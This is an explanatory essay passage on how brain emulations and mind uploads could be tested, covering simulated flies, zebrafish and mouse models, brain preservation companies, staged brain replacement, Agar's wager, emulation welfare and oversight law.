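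The sphinx is not an exact test of Eon's method. The Transmitter reports that Eon also trained its fly with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, but Eon describes hand-set connections and controllers trained by imitation. The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* pointed out that Brunton's team had not checked whether a randomly wired network would do as well. The worm's wiring might have helped, since worms also move rhythmically.

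Shuffling the connections in the brain model would also help to evaluate Eon's fly. If the fly still groomed and fed at the right times, its behaviour would be no evidence that the wiring was right. A fly with shuffled wiring probably wouldn't do so, because Shiu and colleagues have shown that the real wiring links the relevant sensory and command neurons. The brain model therefore seems to influence when the fly grooms or eats, while the controllers determine how it moves, which is an achievement but a much smaller one than uploading a fly.

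### Matching activity in larger brains

Comparing internal activity is a stricter test than watching behaviour, but it can also mislead. ZAPBench, a benchmark for larval zebrafish, uses about two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish, whose head was held still while it watched moving patterns and flashes. Models have to predict about 30 seconds of activity from a short stretch of recording, including activity in a condition left out of the training data.

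One of the models predicts future frames directly from video of the glowing brain, without any information about wiring. It is a simulation rather than an emulation, however accurate its predictions are. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to silence some neurons in a fish and check whether the model predicts the result. The recordings are also too slow to show individual spikes.

A simulation of mouse visual cortex shows why several measures are better than one. In 2020, researchers at the Allen Institute simulated a column of this cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons. They compared its firing rates and its preference for particular directions of movement with recordings from real mice, and used the differences to refine the circuit. Another team later compared the pattern of electric currents across the cortex's layers and found that the model did not reproduce it. They improved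 the match by changing the strengths of connections and adding feedback from other areas.

Lu and colleagues built the Digital Twin Brain, a model of the human brain with 86 billion simulated neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, and fitted it to brain scans of people judging pictures. The simulated scan signals had a correlation of 0.75 with the real ones across the cortex, and above 0.98 in the regions that received input.

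These figures provide almost no evidence about individual neurons. The scans that guided the wiring divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing about two million neurons on average. The model's builders estimated how likely these cubes were to connect, so the model does not contain the particular synapses that might store a person's memories. A human-sized model can therefore match a human brain scan without containing anything that distinguishes one person's memories from another's.

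### Synthetic brains with a known answer

The Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge* proposes a way to test reconstructions without a perfect wiring diagram of a real brain. The organisers create an artificial circuit on a computer and generate the data that researchers might have collected from it. Competitors try to reconstruct the circuit from the data. Because the organisers made every connection, they can identify exactly what a competitor got wrong.

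The scores cover structure, behaviour and dynamics. A competitor's circuit that performs its task but has the wrong connections will score well on behaviour and badly on structure. This would expose a model that gets the right results by the wrong mechanism, which is the main complaint about Eon's fly. The Carboncopies Foundation plans a series of increasingly sophisticated virtual tissues, and compares the challenge to ImageNet, the set of labelled pictures that helped computer vision advance quickly.

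The challenge can show that a method fails, since one that cannot recover a simple artificial circuit is unlikely to recover a real one. Success is weaker evidence, because an artificial circuit contains only the mechanisms its designers chose to include. If they left out signalling peptides, for instance, a method that ignored peptides could get a perfect score and still fail on a worm.

### Imitations built from recordings

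Some projects try to reproduce a person without scanning their brain. The Terasem movement, co-founded by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, invites people to build a "mindfile" of videos, photographs, writing and answers to personality questions. Its supporters hope that future software will turn a detailed enough mindfile into a conscious version of the person. An early demonstration is Bina48, a talking robot head that draws on interviews with Rothblatt's wife, Bina.

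*The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment* (Rothblatt, 2012) describes how experts could test the idea over several decades. Psychologists would assess a person from their recorded interactions, then interview software that draws on the same recordings, and judge whether the software was comparable to the person. Linssen and Koene cite Rothblatt's approach as an example of a statistical model, not an emulation.

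Resemblance is weak evidence in Rothblatt's experiment because the software is designed to produce it. Like the language model trained on a diary, software trained on thousands of hours of a woman's conversation should sound like her. Resemblance is stronger evidence when an emulation is built only from a scan. If the emulation told her jokes and recognised her friends, and nobody had used her conversations to adjust it, the best explanation would be that the scan had captured the relevant mechanisms. The evidence becomes weaker if engineers then tune the emulation until it sounds right.

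Private memories would better distinguish an emulation from an imitation built from the woman's mindfile. Suppose that before her scan, she writes down ten facts that she has never told anyone or recorded before, such as where she hid a ring as a child, and seals them in an envelope. If the question about each fact has 20 equally plausible answers, someone guessing would have about a one in 600 million chance of getting at least eight right. An accurate emulation could get that many right, but an imitation would have to guess, so success would be excellent evidence that the upload had her memories.

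### What neuroscientists expect from a preserved brain

An emulation could pass this test only if the structure of a dead brain still contains the person's memories. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston et al., 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, including memory specialists, in which 70.5 percent agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of their synapses. The respondents did not agree on which physical features, or what level of detail, were essential.

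The respondents were less confident that anyone could recover the information. Their median estimate was about a 40 percent chance that someone could in principle extract any long-term memories from a static snapshot of a brain's structure. They gave a similar chance that a preserved brain's structure would be enough to create a successful emulation. Their median estimates for when emulation might arrive were about 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans.

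Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is more optimistic about timing, suggesting that people alive today may see a human brain running on a computer within the next few decades, partly because AI has made tracing neurons much faster. But faster tracing would not show that the traced structure is sufficient for a faithful emulation. To test that, researchers could teach an animal something, preserve and scan its brain, and check whether an emulation built from the scan retains what the animal learned.

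## What a project would need to check before replacing a brain

Several organisations are trying to emulate brains or preserve them for later emulation, and at least one is already taking payment. They have published far more about neurons than conscious experience.

### Current projects and their claims

Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, has made the boldest claims. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called the fly "a real uploaded animal". He added, "We don't know what its experience is - nobody does," but said Eon takes seriously the possibility that it has experience. In its technical account of the fly, Eon does not discuss experience but says it is drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads. The Decoder reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. The company's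 home page, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, gives its larger aim as making "digital human intelligence a reality".

In *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston told Gizmodo that it is "a category error" to infer experience from the simulation of a conscious system. This is a fair warning against treating a lifelike video as evidence of experience, though functionalists would not accept it as a general rule.

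Nectome wants to preserve people now and leave the uploading to others. As Costandi explains in *Afterlife* (2026), the method fixes the brain with aldehydes, then adds a concentrated antifreeze to prevent ice from forming during cooling. Nectome's founder expects computers will eventually emulate the preserved person's mind and consciousness. In the LessWrong discussion of *Less dead*, the company's representatives explain that they work only in Oregon, with terminally ill people who use the state's assisted-dying law. They had not yet preserved anyone but were selling places in advance at an initial market price of $250,000.

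The evidence for the preservation method is still thin. A commenter on *Less dead* points out that Nectome's latest study used five pigs, and that the first two preservations failed because of a misplaced tube. A scientist at another company, Sparks Brain Preservation, commenting on *Nectome all that I know*, says that Sparks cannot yet reliably preserve the connections throughout a whole human brain. Costandi reports a survey of more than 300 US physicians, whose median estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that preservation under the right conditions could retain enough information for revival.

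Nectome's representatives predict "very impressive uploading results" within a decade, and say that these will show that preservation works. An upload that remembered its owner's life would show that the information had survived, but not that the upload felt anything. MIT made a similar point when it cut its ties with Nectome in 2018, saying that nobody knew whether it was possible to recreate a person's consciousness (Korosec, 2018, *MIT ends contract with Nectome*).

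MIT Technology Review surveyed six ways of prolonging a mind in October 2026. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026), the version in ChinaTechNews, lists conscious avatars as the goal of "mindclones", Martine Rothblatt's software copies of people, and describes them as currently "available in unconscious formats". A head transplant, another of the six, would keep the brain whole and so avoid any doubt about artificial neurons, but mainstream researchers do not believe that surgeons could make a working connection between the head and a new body.

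Other groups are more cautious. The US government's FRONT programme, which funds Hébert's kind of graft, will measure function, not experience. The Carboncopies Foundation offers $100,000 for the first real decoding of a memory from a static brain image. It also runs a journal club on consciousness, because it considers the subject especially important for any future use in humans.

### Faster tools, slower tests

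AI is making some of this work much cheaper. Tracing one neuron and its connections cost about $16,000 in 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect the cost to approach $1 by 2030. At that price, a wiring diagram of a human brain would cost about $86 billion. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, builds AI agents to help complete such diagrams. Ila Fiete, a professor there, describes models that combine a known wiring diagram with machine learning to work out what individual neurons do.

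Zanichelli and colleagues think the main barrier to brain emulation is a lack of experimental data, not of hardware or algorithms. AI can get more out of each recording, but someone still has to record living brains and slice and image dead ones. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* considers the possibility that superintelligent AI will arrive in the next couple of decades. If it does, the neuroscientists' median forecast of about 2125 for a human emulation could be much too late.

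Faster engineering would not speed up every test. If a chip fails only after five years of use, a test would need five years to reveal the failure, even if an AI system designed the chip quickly. AI may therefore shorten the time needed to build an upload more than the time needed to check one.

### When AI has fitted the parts

AI also changes what there is to check. Suppose engineers want to replace a patch of cortex but do not understand how it works. They can record the signals that enter and leave it, and train an artificial network to do the same. Training adjusts the network to reduce

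error = average of (network's output − tissue's output)² over the recorded inputs

This formula contains nothing about what happens between input and output. Training will accept any internal arrangement that gets the outputs right.

Some of the patch's outputs will help produce the patient's statements about experience. If the network copies them well, the patient will keep saying "I am conscious" whether or not any experience remains. The engineers trained the network to preserve that sentence, so hearing it afterwards is evidence only that the training worked.

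Functionalists also have reason to worry about replacing a whole brain region with a network trained on its outputs. Chalmers's arguments concern chips that each do one neuron's job. The network may have no parts that correspond to neurons, so it need not be a functional duplicate at that level, and his conclusion would not cover it.

The recordings would also cover only a small fraction of a patch's possible inputs. A patch with only 20 input fibres, each on or off, could receive 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, different patterns at any moment. Recording the response to 1,000 of them would cover about 0.1 percent. Two networks could respond identically to those 1,000 patterns and differently to most of the rest.

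Engineers would therefore need to compare the inside of the component with the tissue. Four checks would help:

1. Silence or stimulate particular neurons in the tissue, do the same to the matching parts of the component, and compare the effects.
2. Test the component on inputs that the engineers kept out of the training data, including rare ones such as pain or the onset of sleep.
3. Train a second component on the same recordings, but with its internal connections shuffled. If it does just as well, the first one's score is no evidence that its mechanism is right.
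4. Leave out of the training everything recorded while the patient was talking about experience, and see whether such talk survives the replacement.

The third check comes from research on flies, and applying it to a human implant is an extrapolation. The others are inferred from how training works. The last of these is the weakest, because recordings of ordinary seeing and speaking contain much of the same information.

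In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran checks of this kind on a simulated fly. They built a network of 172,433 simulated neurons from the wiring of one fly's brain and nerve cord, and connected it to a virtual body without any training. Under two fixed rules, smells and approaching objects set the firing of sensory neurons, and the firing of motor neurons moved the legs. The simulated fly reached 95 percent of the odour sources in nine arenas. It reached 18 percent when the researchers shuffled the connections, giving each neuron different partners but the same number of connections. It reached 2 percent when they replayed its leg commands with its senses off. This is strong evidence that both the real wiring and sensory feedback guided the fly.

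The researchers also tested 15 pathways whose role biologists already knew, setting the criteria for a pass before each test. Seven passed. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not activate the next neuron in line until the researchers added an electrical connection missing from the wiring diagram. The steering had a subtler fault. When a neuron called DNa02 fires on one side, a real fly turns towards that side, but the simulated fly turned away from the side whose legs received stronger signals. It still found nearly every smell, so nobody could have detected this fault from where it ended up.

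A component that passed all these checks would satisfy a functionalist, at the level of detail the engineers tested, but not a biological naturalist.

### A staged procedure

No published protocol covers the replacement of a human brain. The table lists steps that researchers have proposed and others that follow from the problems they have found.

| Stage | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Emulate small animals first | Researchers can compare the emulation with a living brain that they can record almost in full | Published: Zanichelli and colleagues |
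| Replace part of an animal's brain and follow the animal for years | Some faults, such as a failure to store new memories, appear slowly | Inference |
| Replace a small region in a person, with a switch back to the tissue | Little is at stake at each step, and the patient can return | Published: Moravec's button and Schneider's Chip Test |
| Keep the original tissue alive and connected for months | Surgeons cannot reverse the step, or compare chip and tissue, without it | Partly published: Moravec keeps the tissue until the patient is satisfied |
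| Fix the stopping rules in advance | Patients and engineers will both be tempted to explain away a bad result | Partly published: Schneider's test stops at any loss, but sets no thresholds |
| Give the decision to independent assessors | The builders have money and reputations at stake | Inference, from the neutral teams in the Cogitate experiments |
| Obtain consent that states the unresolved risk | The patient is accepting a danger that no test can exclude | Inference, from ordinary research ethics |

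The first human volunteers could be epilepsy patients whose surgeons already plan to remove a patch of cortex. A chip could take over from the patch for some weeks before the operation, while the tissue was still there for comparison. The patients would risk little beyond what they were already going to lose. But diseased tissue is a poor standard for a chip to match.

Keeping the original tissue also has limits. Neurons that surgeons have silenced for a long time may lose connections, so even if switching back to them works after a week, it might not restore the patient after a year. Animal studies would have to establish how long switching back remains possible.

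Moravec's patient knows when the button is down. A better version would hide this from both the patient and the questioner. A computer would choose at random between chip and tissue, and the patient would say which was active. Someone who is guessing gets 15 or more out of 20 right about 2 percent of the time, so a project could agree beforehand to stop at 15. But a patient who could really tell the difference, but was right only 60 percent of the time, would reach 15 in only about one attempt in eight. With 200 trials and a threshold of 115, the false alarm rate would still be about 2 percent, and the same patient would reach the threshold nearly four times out of five.

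This test detects only differences in the signals that reach the rest of the brain, so a chip with perfect outputs would pass it even if conscious experience had been lost. The project would therefore need other stopping rules. It might stop if the component failed a mechanism check, or if the corrected PCI fell below an agreed value. The team would have to decide before the operation what to do about a patient who talks normally but has a PCI of 0.20, because afterwards everyone involved would favour a particular explanation.

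A patient's report that something is wrong is a reason to stop, even though the cause may turn out to be a faulty connection. Their agreement to carry on is only a weak reason to continue, because a patient who had lost experience might give it just as sincerely. Near the end of the series of replacements, when most of the brain is artificial, the person giving permission for the next step is also the person whose experience is in doubt. The patient would therefore need to set the conditions for continuing while their brain was still intact.

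Nectome has at least sought outside assessment. In the discussion of *Less dead*, its founder reports asking the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth, who has publicly criticised exaggerated claims about Eon's fly, to be heavily involved in certifying the company's preservations. Hayworth would judge the quality of the tissue. The assessors of a brain replacement should include people who hold different theories of consciousness, since a panel of functionalists would be satisfied too easily and no evidence could satisfy a panel of biological naturalists.

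To write an honest consent form, a project would have to tell the patient that no known test can show whether their experience will continue, that they might lose it without anyone noticing, including the patient, and that philosophers disagree about whether the upload would be the same person. Brown, of the McGovern Institute, fears that without this information people could give up their health or agency for a digital model that is not really them.

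### Agar's wager

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that the rational choice is to refuse uploading. If Searle is right that running a program is not enough for thought, uploading is death. If he is wrong, the upload gains something, but a person who refuses also does well, because medicine will by then offer other ways to live longer. The argument, like Pascal's wager about God, is meant to persuade even someone who thinks Searle is probably mistaken.

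Suppose, for illustration, that a successful upload gives 100 good years and a failed one gives none. If p is the probability that uploading preserves both experience and the person, the expected value of uploading is 100p good years.

| Person | Good years if they refuse | Expected years from uploading if p = 0.5 | Uploading is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with today's medicine | 40 | 50 | 0.4 |
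| Healthy, with life-extending medicine | 90 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Dying, with six months left | 0.5 | 50 | 0.005 |

The second row is Agar's case. Refusing is clearly better at p = 0.5 but not at p = 0.95, so the bare possibility that Searle is right is not enough to justify refusing. In *Searle's Wager* (2011), Neil Levy made the related objection that a rule against doing anything that might kill you would forbid too many ordinary actions. Levy also thought Agar had underestimated the benefits of success. If success brought 1,000 good years, even the person in the second row should accept at any p above 0.09.

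Agar replied to Levy in 2012, defending his pessimism about both the risk and the rewards. His argument about risk is stronger than Levy's, because philosophers are so divided about consciousness and identity that a healthy person would struggle to justify a p above 0.9. His argument about rewards is harder to assess, because nobody knows what an upload's life would be like. The neuroscientist Alan Jasanoff, also at the McGovern Institute, asks what would give such a life satisfaction or purpose.

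For a dying person, by contrast, the wager favors preservation even when the odds are poor. The physicians put the chance that enough information survives at 25.5 percent. If there is a 40 percent chance that anyone ever builds the emulation, and a 25 percent chance that the result is conscious and is the same person, then the combined probability is p = 0.0255. That gives about 2.5 expected years, compared with half a year for refusing.

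A dying person may still have something to lose. The calculation leaves out the price and the weeks a patient gives up by choosing the date of their death. It also assumes that the worst outcome is worth zero. A 2 percent chance that the upload would suffer for the equivalent of 100 bad years would cancel the whole advantage.

Gradual replacement lets the patient stop before losing everything, but this avoids the wager only if a loss of experience would be noticeable in time. If experience could fade unnoticed, the patient would still be making the same wager.

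### The risk of creating suffering

A project could also make the opposite mistake and create an emulation that suffers while everyone treats it as a program. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposed that, as a precaution, people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original system and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then get the same consideration as a laboratory mouse.

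The argument for the rule is that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If the emulated mouse feels nothing, researchers who follow the rule waste some effort on its welfare. If it does feel pain, ignoring this could do harm on a scale no animal laboratory could match, because software is easy to copy and rerun. If a team tests 10,000 settings overnight and each run includes one minute of a painful stimulus, a conscious emulation would experience about 167 hours of pain. Even someone who put the chance of consciousness at 5 percent should count that as more than eight hours of expected pain.

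Software also makes some kinds of protection easier. Sandberg points out that researchers could give an emulation painkillers without side effects by blocking the simulated activity that pain depends on. They could also pause a run and save its state instead of deleting it. But blocking pain would make the emulation less faithful, so a team validating the pain system would have to test those circuits separately or in very short runs.

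Researchers can measure activity in an emulation's simulated pain circuits and use the result to find where to apply a virtual painkiller. But whether that activity hurts is as uncertain as whether an upload that reports a headache has one. *The Mousing Problem* (2026) is therefore too optimistic in arguing that emulations such as Eon's turn digital suffering from a philosophical question into one of measurement.

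Sandberg's rule is consistent with the staged procedure because both follow from uncertainty about whether an emulation is conscious. Under Sandberg's rule, a project treats an emulation as possibly conscious and avoids hurting it. Under the staged procedure, the project does not rely on the emulation being conscious, because the same uncertainty is a reason not to destroy a patient's living brain to make one.

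### Law and oversight

Existing law covers only some of this work. In the United States, gradual replacement would fall under the rules for risky brain implants. A company would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration and approval from an ethics committee before testing, and it would have to tell patients about the foreseeable risks. Scanning and copying a preserved brain would mostly fall outside these rules, because the federal rules on human research protect living individuals. An emulated mouse has no protection because the rules on animal experiments in the United States and the European Union apply to live animals.

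The nearest model for filling these gaps comes from research on neural organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells. In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers and patient advocates met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to oversee this work. Stanford's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* describes their conclusions. Local committees review one proposal at a time, so nobody monitors the whole field. The main professional body has substantially revised its guidelines only three times in 18 years, and several participants doubted that it had the expertise to deal with sentience.

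Participants thought current organoids were unlikely to be conscious. The largest contain one or two million neurons, but they lack the connections between thalamus and cortex that mammals seem to need for consciousness. Organoids that have not been transplanted also have no senses, no way to act and no internal state to regulate. These reasons would not reassure anyone about an emulated mouse in a virtual body, because it could have simulated versions of all the features that organoids lack. Someone who thinks simulated versions count should worry more about the mouse than about any organoid.

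The Asilomar participants proposed watching for warning signs before there was proof of sentience. They suggested comparing organoids with simple animals, tracking abilities such as responses to stimuli, and agreeing in advance on the combinations of size, complexity and function that would trigger an ethical review. They did not settle who should run the monitoring and reviews, and their proposals have no legal force. The same approach would suit emulation and brain replacement. The triggers might be the first emulation of a whole mammalian brain, the first run that includes a working pain system, and the first human implant to take over from healthy cortex.
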